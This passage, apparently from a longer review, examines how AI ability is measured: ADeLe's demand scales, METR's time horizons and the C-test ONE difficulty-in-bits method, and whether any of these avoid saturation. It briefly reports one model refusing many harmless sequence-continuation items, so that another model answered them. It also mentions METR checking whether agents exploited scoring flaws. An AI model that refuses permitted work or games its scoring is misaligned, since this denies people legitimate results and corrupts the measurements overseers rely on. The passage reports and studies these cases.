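The supplement includes a logistic regression that, unlike the random forest, assumes equal steps within each scale. Its AUROC was 0.80 on similar items and 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 for the random forest. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the regression cannot represent combinations of demands, but unequal steps could also contribute. Testing other spacings could help separate the two explanations, but they report no such results.

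Another method, a formula that needs no training, subtracts each demand level from the model's ability on the same scale, converts the 18 differences into probabilities with a steepness of 1, and averages them together with the chance of guessing correctly. This comes closest to testing a common unit, because a gap of one level counts the same on every scale. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, about ten times that of the random forest. The abilities came from the same ADeLe results that the formula predicted, so this was not a test on new benchmarks.

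The errors may come partly from the method of averaging. For example, the version that uses a geometric mean predicts a zero chance of success on any question that is impossible to guess, however able the model is. A cleaner test would fit the logistic regression twice, first with a separate weight for each of the 18 scales and then with a single weight shared by all of them. If an extra level had the same effect on every scale, the second version should predict success on new benchmarks about as well as the first.

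## Measuring ability by the length of task in human time

Human working time has no upper limit and, unlike ADeLe's levels, has a true zero and equal units. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, uses it to measure AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a system has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

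### From task times to a horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give a task length of 60 minutes, the square root of 30 × 120. The first version of the task set had 170 tasks in software and research, which took people between one second and 16 hours. A version released in January 2026 has 228. METR runs each agent six times on every task, scores the runs automatically, and checks whether the agent exploited flaws in the scoring.

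It then fits a logistic curve for each system, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

log-odds = α − β × log₂(time)

Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The time horizon is the length at which the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose system A solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to −1.39 over four doublings of task length, or by 0.69 per doubling, so its odds halve each time. The midpoint, where A solves 50% of tasks, is two doublings above 15 minutes, which gives A a time horizon of one hour.

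| Task length | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. A's 80% horizon, for example, is 15 minutes.

An AI system with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks rarely has an even chance on each of them. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Repeated runs on the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time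 alone determined a system's chance of success. Tasks that take people equally long therefore differ considerably in how hard they are for an AI system.

### Twice the time and twice the ability

The zero of the curve's logarithmic axis depends on the unit of time, as on ADeLe's volume scale. METR avoids this problem by converting the midpoint back into time, so system A's horizon is one hour whichever unit METR uses. A statement such as "this system's horizon is twice as long as that one's" is therefore well defined.

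The ratio between two systems' horizons can also have a definite meaning for performance. A's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the length of the task, which is Rasch's multiplicative formula, A/D, with ability and difficulty both measured in hours. A second system with a two-hour horizon, twice A's, and the same slope β would have twice A's odds on every task. Other values of β give a different factor, but that factor is the same for tasks of every length, provided that all the systems share that β.

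METR's main method lets β vary between systems, so the ratio of two systems' horizons depends on the success rate chosen. Suppose system B has a 50% horizon of two hours but a curve half as steep as A's, so that its odds of success fall by a factor of only 1.41 each time task length doubles. Halving the task length four times, to 7.5 minutes, raises B's chance of success to 80%. B's horizon is then twice A's at a 50% success rate but half of A's at 80%.

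In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry tried a single β shared by all systems. Nguyen and Fithian tested shared and separate βs on tasks left out of the fitting, and the shared β did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This supports treating the ratios as meaningful. However, a shared β is estimated from all the systems' results together, so adding a new system can slightly change the old systems' horizons, which cannot happen with separate curves.

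For "twice the human time" to represent a fixed amount of ability, equal steepness is required, and each doubling of human time must also make a task harder for AI systems by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 systems, that can be steep for some task lengths and flat for others. The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

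The two flexible models predicted success better than the shared-β version on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which the flat stretch affects most. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the flat stretch comes from the pooled results.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than they estimate task length.

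Such a score is on an interval scale, though, and the "twice" appears only when the score is converted back into hours. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the related point that the time horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of the system's total score on METR's tasks. On a test with ten tasks at each of the lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, every doubling of the horizon adds about ten solved tasks, whether from one hour to two or from eight hours to 16. The same progress can therefore look steady when plotted in solved tasks and exponential when plotted in hours. Both plots are correct, and the results don't determine which quantity should be called "ability".

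Durations also add up physically, as Campbell required for fundamental measurement, since one hour followed by another makes two hours. Tasks do not always add up this way. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. It reserves long task lengths for work that is hard to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which every repair reveals a new fault. The predicted success rates differ too. System A has about a 0.1% chance of solving ten independent one-hour tasks in a row (0.5 multiplied by itself ten times), but its curve predicts a 9% chance on a single ten-hour task.

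### Whose time is counted

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time, so a system with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

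If METR had timed people who took twice as long on every task, all the horizons would have doubled and the ratios between them would have stayed the same, as if METR had changed its unit. The rate of progress is therefore more dependable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for error in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

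An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose the best systems progress from a one-hour to a 16-hour horizon, which is four doublings, but the professionals who timed the long tasks were stronger than those who timed the short ones. If the people who timed the one-hour tasks would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks, the horizon really doubled five times, and the doubling time is a fifth shorter than it seems. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without further data from METR.

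Comparisons between fields are harder still, because an hour-long task in surgery and one in bookkeeping are rated the same, regardless of how many years of training each requires. The measured time also depends on who does the task. A novice might need a week for something an expert does in an hour, or might never manage it, leaving no time to record. ADeLe, by contrast, rates the knowledge a task requires separately from the time it takes.

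METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) identifies the limited range of tasks as an important weakness of the original estimate. In its follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a system's two-hour horizon in software does not predict its horizon in another profession.

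In some fields, human time hardly predicts whether AI succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's results on video understanding, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of work tasks. Romero and colleagues consider hours of expert work more meaningful than benchmark averages for comparing AI with people, but they object that the sample of people is very specific and that the measure doesn't extend to diverse cognitive tasks. They propose using success rates for the whole world population instead, but these would be hard to apply to METR's longer tasks, which few people could complete.

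### Tasks too long to time

By Nguyen and Fithian's count, experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks, and the rest came from timed attempts. The share of estimates is much higher among long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes the January revision, reports that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An expert's estimate of 20 hours has a physical unit, but it is a judgement about difficulty, which makes it more like a rubric rating than a measured duration.

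The revision also shows how much the horizons depend on which tasks are used. The table gives some of METR's estimates in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | With 170 tasks | With 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |

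Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 89 times on the new ones. The ratio between the two models therefore depends on the choice of tasks, though not on the unit of time. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the faster trend mainly to a slightly different mix of task difficulties, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting the tasks it added.

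When the collection has only a few tasks of a given length, those tasks can strongly affect a model's measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the original version had only six tasks that take humans two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without a comparable gain in other software work.

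By early 2026 the leading models could do most of the long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because there were too few harder tasks to rule out a much longer horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

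METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concentrate on abilities that could speed up AI research itself, and model another measure, MCI, alongside the time horizon. In the second half of their title, they describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original collection, and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

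Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. The original tasks have precise instructions and an automatic test of success, while much real work has neither. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real assignments from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

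Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates this gap. At 80% success, the METR horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's, a difference of more than five doublings. The comparison is between extrapolated figures and company data on different tasks, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Still, a gap this large is a strong reason not to treat a horizon measured on self-contained software tasks as the length of assignment a company can give a model.

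Some of the new tasks have no automatic test of success. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the results. The researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. These grades are only ordinal, so nobody can compare the improvement with a doubling of the time horizon.

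## Measuring difficulty in bits

METR cannot time people on tasks that nobody has finished, and a fitted scale cannot place a benchmark on which every model scores zero. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers behind ADeLe, avoids both problems by calculating an item's difficulty from the item itself. *Artificiality's First Exam* presents his C-test ONE, in which AI systems have to continue sequences. He can estimate each sequence's difficulty in bits before any person or AI system has solved it.

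### Short programs and long searches

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed general-purpose computer. Using a different computer changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string that can be described briefly as "32 repetitions of '01'". A random string of the same length has no such description and can only be written out in full.

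No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Anyone who finds a short program has an upper limit, but usually cannot rule out an even shorter one, because some of the candidates may run forever. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant called Kt, which adds a penalty for running time:

Kt = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of running time)

The Kt of a string is the minimum, over all programs that print it, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps. Suppose one program is 10 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, and another is 15 bits long and takes 8 steps. The first has a total of 10 + 10 = 20 and the second 15 + 3 = 18, so Kt is at most 18. Kt is computable because a search can discard any program that has run too long to give a smaller total.

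This sum measures the effort of a search. Someone who knows nothing about the program could find it by running all possible programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. The 15-bit program would get 1/32,768 of the time. It needs 8 steps, so the search would reach the answer after 8 × 32,768 = 262,144 steps, which is 2^18. Kt is the base-2 logarithm of that number, 18. Levin showed that no other method is faster on every problem of this kind by more than a constant factor. Hutter points out that this factor is too large for the search to be practical in this simple form.

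In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to grade letter sequences in the first C-test. The answers had to be beyond dispute, so each question had one explanation that was significantly less complex than any other that fitted, according to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007). The sequence a, b, b, c, c would fail this condition because the next letter is c if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

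The first C-test calculated Kt on a minimal computer with no knowledge of the world. A program that lists the days of the week therefore has to spell them all out, although most people would find the sequence trivial.

### Pricing a hint with a language model

C-test ONE replaces the minimal computer with a small language model, which Hernández-Orallo calls the reference machine. Its programs are hints, mostly in English. A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and less likely tokens take more bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. The size of a hint in bits is the sum over its tokens.

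The model calculates these probabilities given the visible part of the sequence. After "Mercury, Venus, Earth", a hint about planets takes few bits because the model already assigns it a fairly high probability. An item's difficulty is the smallest number of bits needed for a hint that enables the reference machine to continue the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the machine generates in doing so. If the machine can continue without help, the hint term is zero.

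Levin's theory deals with conventional computer programs rather than language-model reasoning. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) extends the theory to language-model agents that reason in writing, for tasks whose solutions can be verified. The extension needs a new definition of time, because measuring time by the average length of the reasoning gives degenerate results. C-test ONE makes the reference machine's output deterministic and counts the tokens in a single run.

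The reference machine can be much weaker than the systems being tested because it only has to follow a given rule or a shorter hint. The test's designer generates a sequence from the rule, and the systems being tested have to infer the rule from that sequence.

### One sequence from rule to test

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, wrote nearly all the rules. For one item, the software prompted it for a sequence about the months of the year that requires one piece of remembered knowledge and three operations. Gemini's rule takes the name of the *n*th month, reverses it, keeps the first three letters and appends *n*. January becomes yra1, February yra2, March hcr3, April lir4 and May yam5.

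The first check tests whether the rule reliably produces the sequence. Gemini applied the rule several more times without access to its earlier answer and reproduced all 71 terms, so the item was valid.

The next check is for rival continuations. Gemini wrote other rules that give the same first five terms but a different sixth. One keeps the whole reversed name if the month has fewer than five letters, so June becomes enuj6 instead of enu6. The software also added crude rivals, such as repeating the five terms forever. The reference machine, Qwen3-14B, then assigned each rule a length in bits. It was not given the sequence for this check, because copying visible terms would have taken almost no bits.

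The simplest correct rule took 128.3 bits. A rival counts as a serious alternative if it takes at most 20.6 bits more, which is the number needed for the shortest phrase that adds an exception to a rule. The limit was therefore 148.9 bits, and the simplest rival took 159.5, so the item passed. Hernández-Orallo calls an item that passes this check unquestionable. If five terms had not been enough, the software would have tried a longer opening.

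Finally, Qwen3-14B had to produce the next 20 terms after seeing the first five and a hint:

| Hint | Price | Tokens generated | Correct terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 3,000 | 0 |
| nth month | 38.4 bits | 6,000 | 4 |
| Month names reversed | 39.5 bits | 1,792 | 20 |
| English month names reversed | 44.2 bits | 2,496 | 20 |

Without a hint, the model treated the letters as numbers and looked for differences between them. The hint "Month names reversed" was enough for it to solve the item, since the five visible terms already show the numbering and the three-letter limit. This success certified the item, which has a difficulty of 39.5 + log₂(1,792) = 50.3 bits.

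That figure is an upper limit. "Months reversed", which the software measured at 38.0 bits but never tried, would quite possibly have worked too. The true difficulty for Qwen3-14B may therefore be one or two bits lower.

Twelve language models then received the five terms and had to give the next five. Each had three attempts, and an attempt succeeded only if all five terms were correct. The six strongest models succeeded every time, and the twelve together succeeded on 21 of 36 attempts. The most common wrong answer repeated the letters with new numbers (yra6, yra7, hcr8 and so on).

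### Results with twelve models

Gemini produced 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Hernández-Orallo then put these through the later checks with three different reference machines:

| Reference machine | Unquestionable items | Certified items | Correlation of difficulty with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 |

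The correlations compare the ranking of items by difficulty with their ranking by success rate. The examinees included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as well as much weaker models such as OLMo-2-7B. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, success fell steadily as difficulty rose:

| Difficulty | Items | Success of all twelve | Success of the six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
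| 0–50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This is a strong result for a measure that uses no examinee's answers, but much simpler measures do nearly as well. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule has a correlation of −0.68 with success. Counting only the bits for the hint, without the running time, gives −0.78, so the running time, which distinguishes Kt from Kolmogorov complexity, contributes almost nothing here. Kt uses the logarithm of the running time, so even a million tokens would add only 20 bits. Kt seems more useful on harder items. In the upper half of the difficulty range, it has a correlation of −0.48 with the success of the six strongest models, against −0.31 for the length of the rule.

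A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted chance of success is 50%, as on METR's scale and the ADeLe website. Ability is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9 for OLMo-2-7B. The rank correlation between ability and ECI, Epoch's index fitted to many benchmarks, is 0.76. The linear correlation is 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.97. This agreement is encouraging but imprecise, because only ten of the twelve models have an ECI score.

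Some of the individual ability estimates may be unreliable. Claude Fable 5.1 refused so many items that Hernández-Orallo used a version that passes refused requests to another model, and that other model apparently gave about two fifths of the answers. He suspects that Claude refused because the odd-looking sequences resembled attempts to get around the safety filters. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the items, judged the answers and took the test. It did slightly better than expected from its ECI score, but so did GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in making the test.

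The check for rivals also missed some obvious alternatives. One sequence begins "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb". The intended rule repeats the five words, so the next term is "6 mary", but the examinees continued the nursery rhyme. Another sequence gives the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but it shows only five terms, all below ten, so they match the ordinary Fibonacci sequence. Hernández-Orallo inspected the 51 items after the test and found three with this problem. Leaving out those three strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

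### From 190 to 380 bits

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest ability of the twelve models. Its fitted chance of success falls to one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these points the model's supra-intelligence window, where the test could still measure more capable systems.

He describes the window as bounded and sparse. It is bounded because the test has no certified items above 380 bits, so it could not distinguish between two systems that solve everything up to that level. It is sparse because it contains only ten items, none between 303 and 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly on 27% of its attempts at these ten, and solved two of them on most attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the share it can solve runs from 3% to 56%, so the evidence that its success is below one third comes more from the fitted curve than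 from the ten items.

The two items it solved are probably easier than their measured difficulty in bits suggests. The smallest working hints for them spell out familiar lists, such as the days of the week or the colors of the rainbow. The measured difficulty of both items fell when Hernández-Orallo searched for longer, and it may fall further.

The snooker item, at 303 bits, is a better example of an item in the window. It begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. The fourth term comes from multiplying 4 by the value of the brown ball, also 4, squaring the result to get 256, adding the digits to get 13, adding 4 to get 17 and reversing the digits to get 71. The last step halves the number if it is even. After seeing 60 terms, nearly all the examinees continued the colors correctly, but none of the 36 attempts got the numbers right. Qwen3-14B also needed the complete rule. The 60 terms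 reduced the item's bit count only from 303 to 290, because they reveal very little about how the numbers are produced.

Whether there is a window at all depends on the reference machine:

| Reference machine | GPT-5.6 Sol's chance falls to one third | Hardest certified item | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 190 bits | 380 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 178 bits | 187 bits | 9 bits |
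| Qwen3-8B | 283 bits | 190 bits | None |

With Qwen3-8B, the certified items end 93 bits before the region would begin. The hardest item under Qwen3-8B and the start of the window under Qwen3-14B are both at 190 bits by coincidence. The two values are on different scales, since Qwen3-8B generally assigns higher bit values. Qwen3-8B could not carry out the longest rules within its token budget, even when given them in full. One item that Qwen3-14B certified at 201 bits took it 10,464 tokens, more than the other two machines could use. An examiner can be weaker than the examinee, but it must be able to follow the rules of the hardest items.

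OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol, including GPT-6.1 Sol. Hernández-Orallo could add harder items, but he would probably need a stronger reference machine or a larger token budget to certify them. New items would also protect the test against leaked answers.

### Whether the abilities are proportional

An appendix to *Artificiality's First Exam* tests whether the bits form a ratio scale. If they do, a system's ability under one reference machine should be a fixed multiple of its ability under another, with no offset. The test could have failed because Kolmogorov's theory allows complexities on two computers to differ by a constant, and adding a constant to every difficulty would produce such an offset.

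For each pair of reference machines, Hernández-Orallo fitted a straight line to the abilities of the twelve examinees. The offsets were +7, +1 and −3 bits, and all three 95% confidence intervals included zero. Lines forced through zero fitted almost as well, explaining 97 to 99% of the variation. Compared with abilities measured with Qwen3-14B, those measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times as large, and those measured with Phi-4-reasoning were about the same.

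This result is better than that for ADeLe's scales. When Romero and colleagues compared those scales with human success rates, none of the nine fitted lines went through zero. But two of the twelve examinees here are very weak models with abilities near zero under every reference machine, and they keep the fitted lines close to zero at that end. Without them, the offsets are still compatible with zero, but their confidence intervals are wider. Hernández-Orallo presents the test only as a check on whether a ratio scale is possible.

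The zero is also partly a convention. A hint of zero length is a natural zero, but difficulty also includes the logarithm of a running time, whose zero depends on the unit, as it does on ADeLe's volume scale. C-test ONE measures running time in tokens. A model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 28 billion arithmetic operations per token, so counting operations instead would add about 35 bits to every item. This would reduce the ratio of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 2.1 to about 1.7.

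The proportionality test could easily miss this problem. If two reference machines give equal abilities, as Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning nearly do, adding 35 bits to both sets leaves them equal and produces no offset. The change could appear only in the comparisons with Qwen3-8B, as an offset of about 17 bits. The test also cannot show that the steps are equal, because if two sets of abilities are proportional, so are their squares.

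The difficulty of a single item depends much more on the model used to measure it than an ability estimate does. The months item is 50 bits when measured with Qwen3-14B, but 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because those two models needed the whole rule. Another item is 11 bits with Qwen3-14B and 84 with Phi-4-reasoning, and a third is 66 and 8, respectively. Such differences partly cancel out in an ability estimated from dozens of items, but the difficulty of one item means little unless the reader knows which model was used to measure it.

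### What twice as many bits means

Bits are logarithms of search time, so each extra bit doubles the search. Even on a perfect ratio scale of bits, an item at 100 bits would take 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) times as much searching as an item at 50 bits, not twice as much. Going from 100 to 200 bits also doubles the number of bits, but it multiplies the search by 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion.

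Adding a given number of bits always multiplies search effort by the same factor, but doubling the number of bits does not. Doubling does have a meaning in terms of information. When the running time is a small part of the total, an item with twice the difficulty needs a hint with about twice as much information. A reader who takes "twice the ability" to mean twice as much searching will be wrong by an enormous factor.

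The models recognize patterns and try the likely ones first, and they clearly do not search blindly through all possible rules. If GPT-5.6 Sol searched blindly and could just manage items at 160 bits, an item at 150 bits would take about a thousandth of the effort and it would almost always succeed. Its fitted curve gives it only a 56% chance at 150 bits. Its odds of success halve about every 30 bits, while the search required by a blind solver grows about a billionfold. Kt is therefore better understood as an upper limit on the effort a solver needs than as the effort these systems actually make.

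The unit of search effort still has one advantage over ADeLe's levels, because it is defined independently of the test. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing abilities in bits with the amount of computing used to train and run models. If each tenfold increase in computing added the same number of bits, that would be evidence that bits are equal steps in a sense that matters.

### The restriction to sequences

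C-test ONE measures how well a system infers a hidden rule from examples. Science and debugging involve a lot of this kind of inference, but writing a contract or comforting a customer involves much less. The test gives a single number, while ADeLe gives 18. Hernández-Orallo records how many facts and operations each rule needs, but he doesn't turn these counts into separate abilities. The examinees did worst on items with many operations and few facts.

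Sequences are also passive, because the same terms appear whatever the examinee does. An agent in a game or on a computer, by contrast, has to consider how each action will affect what comes next. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* raises this objection to the first C-test, and it applies equally to the new one.

Extending this approach beyond sequences requires deciding whether to measure the complexity of the task or of its solution. In a sequence, the rule that generates the item is also its solution, but in other tasks the two can differ widely. A maze with thousands of irregular walls takes a long description, but "keep your left hand on the wall" may be enough to get out of it. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, argues that difficulty should depend on the complexity of an acceptable solution rather than the complexity of the task. He now proposes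 small games as a next step. Certifying them would mean finding a short strategy that works, which is harder to check than a list of terms.

Some short rules are nearly impossible to infer. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. A rule that gives the first character of the hash of 1, 2, 3 and so on takes one line to state and very little time to run, so its Kt is low, but an examinee would find almost no pattern in the sequence. None of the certified items use such rules, because a language model without other software cannot calculate a hash reliably and so cannot certify the item. A reference machine that could run code could certify such items, and their low Kt would then seriously understate their difficulty.

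The number of bits assigned to each hint also depends on language and culture. The items are in English, and many refer to things like snooker, Michelin stars or the British peerage. A reference machine trained on a lot of text about these subjects will assign the hints fewer bits, while one trained mainly on Chinese texts might not. Hernández-Orallo regards this as a choice that other researchers can change by using a different reference machine. The three machines used so far produced almost identical rankings of the twelve examinees, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, but all the examinees took the same English items.

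## Whether a ratio scale prevents saturation

An ability score can saturate even on a ratio scale with no upper limit, because the test items may all be too easy for the strongest systems. Kilograms also form a ratio scale with no upper limit, but a kitchen scale that stops at 5 kilograms cannot distinguish a 6-kilogram bag from a 9-kilogram one. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues claim that ability curves "based on ratio scales" avoid benchmark saturation, but using a ratio scale does not ensure that the items are hard enough.

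For ability scores to go on separating stronger and stronger systems, five things have to be true:

1. The scale has no upper limit.
2. The levels of existing items stay the same as AI improves.
3. There are items above the ability of the best systems.
4. Someone can assign levels to those items, and check answers to them, before any person or AI system has solved them.
5. The best systems' scores come from their results on such items, without extending a curve past the hardest ones.

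None of these premises requires a true zero, which marks the bottom of the scale and so doesn't help with strong systems. Equal steps matter only for the last premise, and an interval scale also has them.

### Ceilings and zeros

A scale can have a true zero and a ceiling, or neither, or only one of them.

| Scale | True zero | Equal units | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | Yes | Yes | 100% |
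| Mohs scale of hardness | No | No | 10 |
| Elo rating | No | Yes, if its formula holds | None |
| Human working time | Yes | Yes | None |

A ratio scale does not prevent saturation. Benchmark scores are already ratio scales, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, but they cannot go above 100%. Elo ratings have no maximum, even though their zero is arbitrary and they are therefore not a ratio scale.

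Removing a ceiling is easy, since converting percentages to log-odds is enough, but the conversion adds no information about the systems.

Elo ratings can often still distinguish between players as they improve, because strong players can test each other. But two perfect players of noughts and crosses will draw every game, so further games cannot distinguish between them.

An unlimited ratio scale is not enough to prevent saturation, as human working time shows most clearly. In January 2026 METR increased the number of its tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated".

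Zhou and colleagues support their claim with plots of accuracy and ability against model size for the Llama and distilled families. Accuracy flattens on many benchmarks, which they attribute to the 100% limit and to faulty questions, while the ability curves still show clear trends. But the largest Llama model solved only 68% of all items and the largest distilled model 75%, so the plots show little about what happens when a system solves every item. The ability plots also flatten between the two largest models in each family.

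### Fixed levels and harder items

Fixed levels let people compare old results with new ones, but they don't prevent saturation, because items that keep their levels still become easy as systems improve. Fixed levels also don't require a ratio scale. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is only ordinal, and it has had talc at 1 and diamond at 10 for two centuries.

At least one of ADeLe's scales, atypicality, cannot stay fixed. An item from a public benchmark becomes less atypical each time someone republishes it, so its atypicality level should fall over time, even with the same rubric and rater.

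The supply of hard items doesn't depend on the type of scale. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ADeLe has "very few high-quality level 5+ items". They suggest using less adversarial variants of questions from Humanity's Last Exam for a second version. In May 2026, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still offered the first version on its website and invited other researchers to add benchmarks and expand the rubrics to other levels.

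On some scales, the battery's hardest items may be easier than their labels suggest. Romero and colleagues fitted lines to estimated human success rates. According to those lines, a level 5 comprehension item is only about as hard as the tenfold rule predicts for level 2, while a level 5 volume item is about as hard as the rule predicts for level 7. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some of the comprehension and spatial levels down and finding harder items for new levels 4 and 5. If they are right, a system could solve all the comprehension items long before it could solve all the volume items.

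Even a new set of hard items may not stay hard for long. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a collection of long programming tasks. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch believes would take a human engineer weeks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an April 2026 critique of METR's tests, a METR researcher said that models seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development.

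The best evidence that people can grade the difficulty of items before anyone solves them comes from the C-test in *Artificiality's First Exam*, which starts from a known rule. In other fields, an answer may be easy to check even when the item's difficulty is unknown. For instance, software can check a proof of an open conjecture, but Hernández-Orallo notes that nobody knows where to place such a problem on a difficulty scale until someone solves it. Scales fitted to many models have the same limitation.

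### Two systems with identical results

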